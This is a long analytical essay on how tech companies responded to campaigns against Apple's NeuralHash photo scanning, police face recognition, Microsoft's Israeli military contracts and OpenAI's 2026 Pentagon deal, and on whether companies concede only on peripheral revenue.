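Besides Dean's departure, investors had to worry that day about Hassabis giving up the daily management of DeepMind and the delay of a new Gemini model. The Korean reporter 설 (2026), in *구글 '전설' 제프 딘 떠나고 허사비스 바통 이어⋯AI 조직 개편에 시장 '술렁'*, also pointed to earlier departures. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic. Google lost Dean, Shazeer and Jumper in one year and continued developing Gemini under a new head of AI.

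Dean's exit was also very different from the one Turner had hoped for. He left to start a research company, in which Google agreed to invest, and Google called the parting friendly. There is no sign that he left because of the Pentagon deal. If he had resigned in protest in April and taken colleagues with him, Google would have had a much harder few weeks, but it would still have had to weigh that against angering the government.

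Nobody knows whether Dean made such a threat. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that he didn't. That assumes the threat would have worked, which is itself in question. Dean may have objected privately and lost, or he may have decided to do no more than sign the brief.

More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the April letter, but senior names alone were not enough. Signing didn't commit anyone to leaving, and people with that much influence often have the most to give up. They may also believe, as Hassabis has argued, that they can do more good by staying. Turner thinks the contract proves Hassabis wrong, though an outsider can't tell whether the terms would have been worse without him.

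A strike at DeepMind would withhold the work of many skilled people at once rather than depend on one famous person's conscience, and the strikers could return to their jobs afterwards. Liguori told Steinhorn that companies could not withstand a work stoppage by the people behind Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, but that DeepMind's staff were not close to a strike.

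## How experts and advocates stopped Apple's photo scanning

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Security experts and civil liberties groups criticized the plan. Apple postponed it within a month and dropped it in December 2022. Since then, child-safety campaigners and victims have tried to make Apple search iCloud for such images, so far without success.

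### How the system would have worked

Many companies already used their own servers to check the photos users shared for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Apple proposed to do the first part of the check on the user's phone. It would check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so users could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos.

The system relied on software called NeuralHash, which turns a picture into a 96-bit number known as a hash. Most hashes change completely if a single pixel changes, but NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, so a picture should keep the same number after someone resizes or crops it. The phone would compare each photo's hash with those of known CSAM, so it could recognise copies of images that child-safety organisations had already collected, but not new pictures of abuse. It also didn't check for nudity, so a parent's photo of a child in the bath should not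 have matched anything.

Apple (2021) set out the process in a technical document that month:

1. Child-safety organisations under at least two different governments supply hashes of known CSAM. Apple discards any hash that comes from only one country and builds an encrypted list of the rest into the phone's operating system.
2. The phone compares each photo with the list and uploads the encrypted result alongside the photo. The phone itself never learns whether there was a match.
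3. Apple's servers can't read any of the results until an account has about 30 matches. They can then open only the matching results, each of which contains a low-resolution copy of the photo.
4. A second perceptual hash, which Apple keeps secret, checks those copies for false matches.
5. An Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show CSAM, Apple closes the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

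Phones would also send some dummy results, so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches before it reached 30.

### Why chance errors were not the main worry

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million innocent photos and found three false matches with NCMEC's list. To be cautious, it assumed the real error rate would be one in a million, about 33 times higher.

If one photo in a million produced a false match, someone with 20,000 photos would have a 2% chance of at least one. Among a billion such users, that would be about 20 million people, so Apple could hardly treat a single match as evidence of a crime. But if the errors are independent, a user would need nearly 6 million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion, the limit Apple had set. The errors may not be fully independent, because many similar photos of one scene could all match the same image. Even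 then, an Apple employee would also have to mistake those photos for CSAM before Apple wrongly reported the user.

An outside test broadly supported Apple's figures. Brad Dwyer (2021), a co-founder of the image-recognition company Roboflow, ran NeuralHash on 1.43 million pictures from a public collection. He found two pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash, one of a nail and a ski, the other of a hatchet and a worm. The software worked better than he had expected, and he was more worried about who controlled the list than about its accuracy.

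In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later tested pictures of human faces and found several false matches after computing only about 65,000 hashes, where an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 280 trillion. People's photo libraries are full of faces, so Apple's test may have understated the risk of false matches for some users. Still, Apple measured its error rate against NCMEC's actual list, and the threshold and human review would have caught most mistakes.

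### How people could have fooled the software

Deliberate false matches were a more serious problem. In August 2021, researchers extracted an early version of NeuralHash that was already on iPhones. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had altered pictures so that their hashes matched those of other images they had chosen. The programmers also released a tool that let anyone do the same.

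Someone who knew the hash of a listed image could use this method to make an innocent-looking picture match it. They could send 30 such pictures to a journalist, hoping the journalist would save them to iCloud. Apple's secret second hash and its reviewers would probably have protected the journalist. But if thousands of people saved altered pictures, the reviewers might have had little time for real cases.

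Criminals could also try to avoid detection by altering their pictures. Abelson and colleagues cited an experiment on perceptual hashes in which 99.9% of pictures no longer matched the originals after researchers made almost invisible changes to them. Putting the software on phones made such attacks easier to develop, because attackers could test each change on their own devices. A company that scans photos on its own servers can hide its software and limit how often anyone uses it.

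### What governments might have demanded

On 19 August 2021, more than 90 organisations asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to abandon the plan, in an open letter published by the ACLU (2021). They warned that governments would press Apple to look for other images, such as photos of protests or human rights abuses, and to search photos that users had never uploaded.

Apple promised to refuse any such request. It pointed out that no single government could add an image to the list, because the same hash had to come from organisations in two countries. Every iPhone in the world would carry the same list, and outside auditors could check how Apple had put it together. Even if someone managed to add a picture of a protest, Apple's reviewers would see that it wasn't CSAM and would not report the user.

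Abelson and colleagues replied that all these protections depended on Apple continuing to enforce them. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company. In September 2021, under pressure from the Russian government, it removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Two allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could also submit the same hashes. The European Union, Britain and Australia already had laws that could force companies to use existing scanning systems to search for new kinds of material.

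This was the critics' best argument, because Apple could not answer it with better engineering. Once Apple had built the system, it could no longer tell a government that it had no way to search people's phones for particular pictures, only that it was unwilling to.

Abelson and colleagues also objected to moving the search onto a device that people regard as private. Antivirus software scans a phone's files too, but it does so to protect the owner, whereas Apple's software would have scanned photos for grounds to report the owner to the authorities. Apple planned to scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud, and other companies might have scanned photos after they were uploaded to their own services. But Apple could have removed the iCloud limit with a software update.

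### The child-safety case for scanning

Supporters of the plan were concerned about people whose abuse had been photographed or filmed. Copies of these images can circulate for years, and each new viewer violates the victim's privacy again. Sarah Gardner, who heads the child-safety campaign Heat Initiative, argued that Apple's system would remove millions of such images from iCloud while respecting survivors' privacy. Victims were already being harmed, while the government abuses that critics feared might never happen.

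Scanning also finds a lot of material. Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in 2020. Some of those reports may have concerned copies of the same images, but the number suggests that many people who share CSAM don't disguise it, even on services that scan for it. Scanning may therefore still catch these people, even if more careful criminals can evade it.

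Apple's design was also more private in some ways than the scanning other companies already did. A company that checks photos on its own servers must be able to read all of them. Apple would have learned nothing about the photos of anyone with fewer than about 30 matches.

Abelson and colleagues doubted that the benefits would be large enough. Most CSAM had been video for some years, and Apple's system scanned only still pictures. There were also no proper statistics on how many of the millions of existing reports led to investigations or convictions. These are good reasons to expect less from the system, but they don't show that it would have been useless. Whether it was worth building depended mainly on how likely Apple was to keep refusing governments' demands, which no test could establish.

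### From delay to cancellation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticised the plan the day Apple announced it. Apple first tried to save the plan by explaining it better. It disclosed the threshold of 30 matches only after the criticism began, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, and offered to let an independent auditor oversee the system. The protests continued, as Fortune (2021) reported, and on 3 September Apple postponed the launch "based on feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others".

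Companies rarely name the people who changed their minds, so this statement is unusually good evidence that the critics caused the delay. A commentator for the legal website Lawfare, who had reviewed the plan himself, also thought the controversy had become too great for Apple to withstand. *Bugs in our Pockets* can't have influenced the delay because it came out six weeks later, but it may have helped persuade Apple not to revive the plan.

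The open letter had also asked Apple to abandon a separate feature for children's accounts. Software on the phone would warn a child who was about to send or view a sexually explicit picture in Messages, Apple's texting app. If a child under 13 went ahead, the software could also alert parents who had signed up. The groups feared that these alerts would endanger children with abusive parents and reveal some young people's sexuality to hostile families.

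Apple kept the warnings but dropped the alerts to parents before launching the feature in December 2021. According to EFF, it also changed "sexually explicit" to "naked", as LGBTQ+ advocates had requested. The feature does not compare pictures with a list or send anything to Apple or the police, so most of the objections to photo scanning did not apply to it. Apple later turned the warnings on by default for all children's accounts and extended them to video.

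On 7 December 2022, Apple (2022) announced Advanced Data Protection, which lets users encrypt most of what they keep in iCloud so that Apple cannot read it. The same day, it told *Wired* that it had dropped the photo-scanning plan. In the statement, which Gizmodo quoted, Apple said companies could protect children without "combing through personal data".

So Apple did more than its critics had asked for in the summer of 2021, when they mainly wanted it to leave iCloud as it was. EFF, which had also campaigned for years for encrypted iCloud backups, called the new option a big win for privacy. But users have to turn it on, and those who don't still depend on Apple to protect their data.

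### Apple adopts the critics' argument

In August 2023, Gardner wrote to Cook that the Heat Initiative was about to start a public campaign. She asked Apple to detect, report and remove CSAM from iCloud, and to give users a way to report it. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied the next day that the company had considered scanning from almost every angle and found no practical way to do it without endangering users' security and privacy (Apple, 2023).

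Some of his reasons were close to those Apple had rejected two years earlier.

| Concern | Apple in 2021 | Apple in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments demand other searches | Apple will refuse, and auditors can check the list | Users can't be sure that nobody has changed what the tool looks for |
| Innocent people come under suspicion | The chance is below one in a trillion per account | Other companies' scanning has caught parents who shared normal baby photos |
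| Scanning weakens security | Apple learns nothing about accounts below the threshold | Scanning gives data thieves new openings |

The comparison in the second row is a little unfair to Apple's design, because the parents Neuenschwander mentioned had shared new pictures of their children, and NeuralHash was meant to recognise only copies of known images. But his point about governments applied fully to the 2021 plan, and it was almost the same argument the 90 organisations had made.

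Apple may have been sincerely persuaded, since Neuenschwander said the company had consulted human rights groups and security experts as well as child-safety advocates. The argument was also convenient, because by 2023 Apple was promoting encrypted storage and needed a good reason to refuse Gardner's request, which its former critics had supplied.

### Lawsuits by victims and West Virginia

In 2024, two women using the names Amy and Jessica sued Apple on behalf of about 2,680 victims. They said people had stored and shared images of their childhood abuse on iCloud for years, and that Apple had chosen not to use the available technology to find the images. According to IT之家's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责，328亿美元CSAM集体诉讼被驳回* (2026), they cited the abandoned NeuralHash plan. Announcing the system therefore created a legal risk for Apple, because victims could argue that the company knew about the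 problem and had already designed a solution.

The plaintiffs asked for $32.8 billion, or about $12 million per victim, and for a court order requiring changes to iCloud. Judge Noël Wise dismissed an early version of the suit but let them revise it. In July 2026, she dismissed it again and barred them from refiling the same claims. *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple* (Chawake, 2026) attributes the result to a 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Wise also found that federal law does not require Apple to search for CSAM.

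Wise wrote that the victims "deserve better" and called on both Apple and lawmakers to act, according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*. She did not endorse Apple's decision. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they were considering an appeal.

West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law (Sellers, 2026, *A West Virginia lawsuit against Apple will remain in West Virginia courts*). The state calls its case the first by a government body over CSAM on iCloud. It argues that Apple's business practices and design choices shield the material from detection. In July, a federal court sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*).

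The 1996 law could still defeat West Virginia's claim if the court decides that the state is really complaining about what users stored. New Mexico won a large penalty against Meta under state consumer law, but that case concerned Meta's own misleading statements. West Virginia may need to show something similar about Apple.

### Why the campaign succeeded

Apple had little to lose by dropping the plan. It had not launched the system, so no users relied on it, and it had never expected to earn money from it. Facebook, by contrast, would have had to give up part of its main business to satisfy critics of its targeted advertising. Apple did lose the engineering work it had put into the plan, and it later faced the Heat Initiative's campaign and two lawsuits. But executives deciding whether to postpone the launch in September 2021 could see the anger over scanning much more clearly than the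 possible consequences of abandoning the plan.

Going ahead with the plan could have harmed Apple's reputation for privacy, which helps it sell iPhones. EFF argued that Apple could not scan phones this way and still keep its privacy promises to users. There seems to be no evidence that customers stopped buying iPhones over the plan, so the threat was mostly to Apple's image. That threat was unusually strong because critics were holding Apple to its own standard.

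The critics could also test Apple's claims. Apple had published its design in detail, which Abelson and colleagues praised, and the code was already on people's phones. This let outsiders find weaknesses within days and show them to reporters. Facebook's critics in 2018 had no comparable way to examine how the company handled data and had to rely on a whistleblower and leaked documents.

The false matches probably mattered more for their effect on public confidence than as a technical problem, since Apple had already planned a second hash to catch them. The demonstrations made it harder for Apple to present the system as finished and safe, and they came just as the civil liberties groups were publishing their letter. Apple also could not easily claim that its critics had misunderstood the design, because *Bugs in our Pockets* had Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of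 modern cryptography, among its 14 authors.

Finally, no American law required Apple to scan. If Congress passes one, as Judge Wise suggested, Apple may have to reconsider. Apple could revive the plan even with iCloud encrypted, because the phone would check each photo before encrypting it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices and that the company has not said what it is for.

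## Which parts of their business companies gave up

No company in these campaigns voluntarily gave up core revenue, the business that brings in most of its income. Facebook, for example, kept its targeted advertising through a privacy scandal and a $5 billion fine. Companies were less consistent about peripheral lines, meaning products, contracts or plans that bring in little of their income. Google gave up a $15 million drone contract in 2018, but Google and Microsoft also refused demands that would probably have cost them less than 1% of their sales.

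### The campaigns compared

The table lists each campaign's main demand and the rough share of the company's revenue that came from the activity the campaign targeted. It leaves out #DeleteFacebook, which made no specific demand.

| Campaign | Main demand | Share of revenue | What the company gave up | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017 | Leave Trump's advisory council | None | Kalanick's seat | Yes |
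| YouTube, 2017 | Keep ads away from extremist videos | About 7% of Alphabet's, counting all YouTube ads | Ads on its smallest channels; advertisers also got new controls | Yes |
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Drop the contract and all work on warfare technology | 0.01% for the contract | The contract's renewal, and AI for weapons | Contract yes; weapons pledge only until 2025 |
| Google, Dragonfly, 2018 | Cancel the search app for China | None yet | The app | Yes, as far as is known |
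| Google, walkout, 2018 | End forced arbitration | None | Forced arbitration | Yes |
| Facebook, FTC case, 2018–19 | Collect and use less personal data | Nearly all | $5 billion and 20 years of supervision, but no general limit on data | Order still in force |
| Facebook, 2020 | Stricter rules on hate speech | Unclear | Labels, audits and a ban on Holocaust denial | Partly |
| Apple, 2021 | Drop photo scanning | None | The plan | Yes |
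| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | Drop the Israeli cloud contract | Under 1% | Nothing | – |
| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | Refuse classified work | Undisclosed, probably under 1% | Nothing | – |

Uber, Google and Apple made concessions on five matters that brought in almost no revenue at the time. But Google refused to give up Nimbus or the classified use of Gemini, which also brought in little compared with its total sales. It seems that companies can afford to give up a small share of their revenue but are not therefore likely to do so.

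For Google, conceding also risked breaching the Nimbus contract and provoking government retaliation over the Pentagon deal. Luders's concession cost includes such losses, so measuring it only as a share of revenue misses them.

Nearly all the evidence on core revenue comes from Facebook. The company may have resisted because of how much it earned from targeted advertising, or because Zuckerberg believed in that advertising and controlled most of the votes. The pattern would be more convincing if a company with different leadership had resisted a similar demand.

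### Police face recognition in 2020

In June 2020, two weeks after police murdered George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all restricted their sales of face-recognition software within four days.

IBM was the first company to withdraw, and it gave up the most. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress on 8 June that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (quoted in *Why IBM decided to halt all facial recognition development*, Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center). This applied to every customer, not just the police. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the boldest such move yet by a big technology firm. However, the phrase "general purpose" still allowed IBM to build systems for particular clients, and it is unclear how much the company had been earning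 from the software.

Amazon followed on 10 June, barring police from using its face-recognition technology for a year in the hope that Congress would pass rules in that time (*We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*). The ACLU had led a coalition against sales to police since revealing them two years earlier, according to ACLU (2020). Amazon had never said how many police departments used Rekognition, but at least two were known, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition* (Detrick, 2018) reported that Orlando's police, one of two departments in an Amazon pilot, had already let their contract lapse in 2018. The sales were almost certainly trivial for a company of Amazon's size.

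Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial-recognition service, was narrower than it first sounded. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's service terms and found that on 24 June 2020 they didn't mention the moratorium. Two days later, they included it but limited it to criminal investigations. Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, and ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension but wanted more. The service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still contained the moratorium in 2026. They bar police departments from using one feature, face comparison, in criminal investigations. Police may still use that feature to look for missing people, and the ban doesn't cover Rekognition's other features, such as detecting objects in a video.

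It is also uncertain whom the pledge covers. In January 2024, FedScoop found a Justice Department listing for an FBI project that used Rekognition, and noted that Amazon hadn't made clear how the moratorium applied to federal agencies. Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the listing showed a violation. A former employee has also accused the company in a British lawsuit of selling face recognition to UK police, which Amazon denies, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

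Microsoft gave up the least. On 11 June, its president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell facial recognition software to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). He said that Microsoft didn't supply it to any American police department at the time (Los Angeles Times, 2020, *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*), so Microsoft lost no existing customers. The promise also didn't mention police in other countries.

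All three decisions fit the idea that companies concede on peripheral lines of business, but they are weak tests of it. Amazon's pledge is the most informative because its terms have been public for more than six years. It is still in place, but it lets police buy much of what Amazon sells.

### Instagram Kids

In March 2021, news leaked that Facebook was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13. Consumer groups and politicians asked it to stop, according to EPIC's *Facebook Pauses Development of “Instagram Kids”* (2021). Fortune (2021) reported that 44 state attorneys general also urged the company to drop the project. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Facebook's own research had found Instagram harmful to a sizable share of young users, especially teenage girls.

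Facebook paused work on Instagram Kids on 27 September 2021, before the app had launched or earned any money. Adam Mosseri, who ran Instagram, announced the pause in *Pausing “Instagram Kids” and Building Parental Supervision Tools* (2021). He wrote that building the app was still "the right thing to do" and that the company would use the pause to show parents and policymakers the app's value. He also promised supervision tools that parents of teenagers could choose to use.

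The attorneys general had asked Meta to cancel the app. Meta only paused it, but does not appear to have released it since. Meta kept running the existing Instagram, which teenagers already used and which earned money. A letter was enough to stop an app with no revenue, but nearly every state had to sue to win limits on teenagers' use of Meta's apps, which came five years later in the August 2026 settlement.

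### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to withdraw services from an Israeli military unit is a harder test of campaign pressure, because the military was a paying customer. On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) identifies the unit as Unit 8200, part of military intelligence. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its terms of service prohibited this kind of use.

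Microsoft employees had raised concerns since 2024. In late August 2025, protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president, at its headquarters in Redmond, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). On 25 September, Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions of the Israeli defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. His message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, added that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

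The *Guardian*'s reporting probably mattered more than the protests. Microsoft had announced in May that earlier reviews found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, and months of employee complaints hadn't changed its position. Smith thanked the newspaper for information that Microsoft could not have obtained without looking at a customer's data. He also acknowledged that many employees cared about the issue, so the protests may have sped up the decision. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), an investor filing by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, says that Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in the protests.

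Only part of the account's value is public. The +972 Magazine article *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported that the ministry spent $10 million on 19,000 hours of Microsoft engineers' time between October 2023 and June 2024, a rate of about $13 million a year. Microsoft's revenue in 2020 was $143 billion, according to AFSC, a Quaker peace organisation, so the engineering work would have been about 0.01% of it. Storage and AI services cost extra, but even an account worth $500 million a year would have been only 0.35% of Microsoft's 2020 revenue, and the company has grown a great deal since.

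Microsoft stopped one small part of its business with the Israeli military and kept another. The investor filing reports at least 635 Israeli military subscriptions, and Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that Israel's defense ministry still buys software, cloud and AI services. Activists had wanted Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military and were still asking it to do so in August 2026, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

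Microsoft's terms of service are a better explanation for what it gave up than share of revenue, since the part it gave up and the part it kept were both tiny. The terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, so Microsoft could enforce an existing rule against one unit without accepting the activists' view of the war. Google's Nimbus contract ruled out this kind of selective withdrawal.

Microsoft's withdrawal has lasted, but it may not have protected anyone from surveillance. Sources told the *Guardian* that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Other defence units have since moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google, and the ministry reportedly wants a smaller Microsoft contract when the current one ends this year. If a loss of trust in Microsoft contributed to these changes, disabling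 a few subscriptions cost the company much more than they were worth.

Microsoft also promised stricter reviews of national-security contracts before signing them and set up an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. Some shareholders also want a public report on whether Microsoft's human-rights checks work. Their proposal won just over 26% of the vote in December 2025 and comes up again on 8 December 2026. The proposal, published by IPJC (2026), points out that the misuse was found by a newspaper rather than by Microsoft's own checks.

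### Demands that reached a core business

In response to advertisers in 2017, YouTube changed its main business, advertising, within weeks. The advertisers were the customers paying for that business, and they wanted a better version of it. YouTube gave up the small share of income that came from its smallest channels to protect the rest, as one would expect of a company guarding its core revenue.

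Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC is the clearest case in which outsiders imposed duties on a company's core business. This was possible only because Facebook had violated a legal order, and how Facebook earned money still changed little. The states' 2026 settlement goes further, because teenagers locked out of Instagram at midnight see no ads there. Both settlements suggest that outsiders need legal power to change a company's core business, but that even with it they may not change much.

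### When a small line grows

A company that gives up a small line of business also gives up whatever that line might become. AFSC counted at least $17.9 billion in US government work for Microsoft between 2004 and 2021, including work through other contractors, or about $1 billion a year. In October 2019, Microsoft won the JEDI contract (Harney, 2019, *Microsoft Wins $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract, Beating Amazon*), which at its full value of $1 billion a year would have doubled that average. The original award was for only $1 million (Israel Hayom, 2021, *Pentagon cancels $10B JEDI cloud contract with Microsoft*), so the contract would have looked trivial if judged by guaranteed revenue alone.

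An account can grow even faster during a war. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) found that the Israeli military's use of the two companies' AI tools in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the October 2023 Hamas attack. OpenAI had relaxed its ban on military use early in 2024, and Google dropped its weapons pledge a year later. OpenAI and Google made these promises when they had little military business to lose.

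Market growth could explain why those promises didn't last while Apple's and Uber's concessions did. No large market developed in scanning customers' photos for abuse or advising President Trump. Amazon is a partial exception. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* describes the business it has built up with police and intelligence agencies. Amazon has still kept its police moratorium, perhaps because the moratorium restricts so little of that business. Market growth also doesn't explain every reversal. Meta loosened its hate-speech rules in 2025 when the politics had changed, without any obvious new source of revenue.

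### Reasons to doubt the pattern

These campaigns are well known, and campaigns that win are more likely to become well known than those that fail. Suppose activists make 200 small demands and 20 large ones, and companies grant a tenth of each, or 20 small and 2 large. Someone who studied only the victories would find that 10 in 11 were small and might conclude that companies protect their core business, even though companies granted both kinds of demand at the same rate. The table includes some failures, which reduces this bias, but those failures are well known too. One that few people remember is the 2018 petition asking Amazon and IBM to refuse Pentagon work.

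Once the outcome is known, it is also easy to label part of a business core or peripheral to fit the hypothesis. Ads brought in nearly all of YouTube's revenue, but YouTube's ads were only about 7% of Alphabet's. Facebook's hate speech rules governed the service that earned nearly all its money, but tightening them might have cost it almost no ad revenue. A supporter of the hypothesis could call the rules core to explain why Facebook resisted changing them, then peripheral to explain why it later banned Holocaust denial.

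Companies may have wanted to drop some of these activities anyway. That may be true of IBM's exit from face recognition, and the suspicion is stronger for Microsoft's 2020 promise, since Microsoft had no police customers in the United States to lose. It is weaker where a company first spent weeks defending the activity. Google's executives argued for Maven and expected the work to grow, Apple tried to save its scanning plan by explaining it better, and Mosseri was still defending Instagram Kids on the day he paused it.

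### A definition that could be fixed in advance

A fair test would need a definition of "peripheral" that researchers apply before they know whether a company has conceded. They could start on the day a campaign publishes its demand.

1. Write down exactly what the company would have to stop doing if it granted the demand in full.
2. Find how much revenue that activity brought in during the last financial year.
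3. Find the largest yearly amount that public contracts, bids or company documents suggest the activity could bring in within three years.
4. Divide the larger of these two amounts by the company's total yearly revenue. Call the demand peripheral if the result is under 1%, core if it is over 10%, and intermediate otherwise.
5. Separately record any other large cost of conceding, such as breaking a contract or angering a government.

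The thresholds are arbitrary, but researchers couldn't change them to fit the outcome. The third step exists because of cases like JEDI, and the fifth because of Nimbus.

Google's 2018 choices show how the wording of a demand affects the result. The leaked emails about Maven mentioned a budget of $250 million a year, so dropping Maven and its follow-on work would have cost Google at most 0.23% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue of $110.9 billion, a peripheral share. Refusing all Pentagon work would also have meant giving up a chance at JEDI, worth up to $1 billion a year, which would have raised the total to about 1.1%, an intermediate share. Google dropped Maven and kept looking for other Pentagon work. But an outsider in April 2018 would have known only Diane Greene's figure of $9 million and would have underestimated what Google hoped to earn.

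Under the same procedure, the YouTube advertisers' demand was peripheral, since even a million of the dropped channels would have brought in less than 0.1% of Alphabet's revenue. A demand that Facebook stop targeting ads would be core. Stop Hate for Profit's demands can't be classified without an estimate of how much revenue stricter rules would have cost.

These cases can't count as evidence for the definition because they shaped it. To test it, researchers would have to collect every demand that campaigners made of a set of companies over a year or two, including those that newspapers ignored, and classify them all before looking at the results. They would also have to keep checking the concessions for a long time, since Google kept its weapons pledge for more than six years before dropping it.

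## The 2026 ChatGPT boycott and OpenAI's Pentagon contract

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the government blacklisted its rival Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Many people deleted ChatGPT that weekend, and some of OpenAI's own researchers publicly criticised the deal. By Monday the company had announced tighter limits on surveillance, but it kept the contract. QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, had started weeks earlier with a different demand, and there is no sign that OpenAI's leaders have met it.

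### How QuitGPT began

QuitGPT began in early February as a loose campaign on Reddit, Instagram and its own website, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. It asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and use another chatbot. The organisers were angry about political donations. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, and another $25 million to a fund that lobbies for looser AI regulation (Financial News, 2026). Other people joined because the immigration agency ICE was screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model (TechRadar, *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*).

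On an early version of its website, QuitGPT promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop spending on elections. #DeleteFacebook never had such a clear demand, and meeting this one would have cost OpenAI no revenue. But OpenAI called its staff's donations personal, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), so the company could say it had nothing to concede. Brockman himself would have had to agree to stop donating, and he presumably cared about the causes he had funded.

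QuitGPT argued that ChatGPT was vulnerable to a boycott because its users were young and progressive, many didn't know about the alternatives, and OpenAI was losing three times as much as it earned. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, the historian Rutger Bregman put the company's expected loss for 2026 at $14 billion and said that cancelling a subscription took ten seconds. But a company with losses that large depends on money from investors as well as subscribers, so a boycott would hurt it mainly by making investors doubt its growth.

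### Why the government blacklisted Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The relationship broke down after the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions on military use and permit "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

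On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th.

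At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Congress had created the label in 2010 to exclude suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

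OpenAI's deal followed within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had voiced support for Anthropic's position earlier that week (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Altman said he had moved quickly to calm a dispute that threatened the whole industry, and he asked the Pentagon to withdraw the label. Still, it looked to many people as if OpenAI had taken business from a competitor being punished for its principles.

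### What OpenAI changed in the contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from the original contract and the language that the company announced on 2 March. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

| Subject | Original extracts | Announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Overall permission | All lawful purposes | No change |
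| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with existing law |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking of Americans with it |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | They need a separate agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

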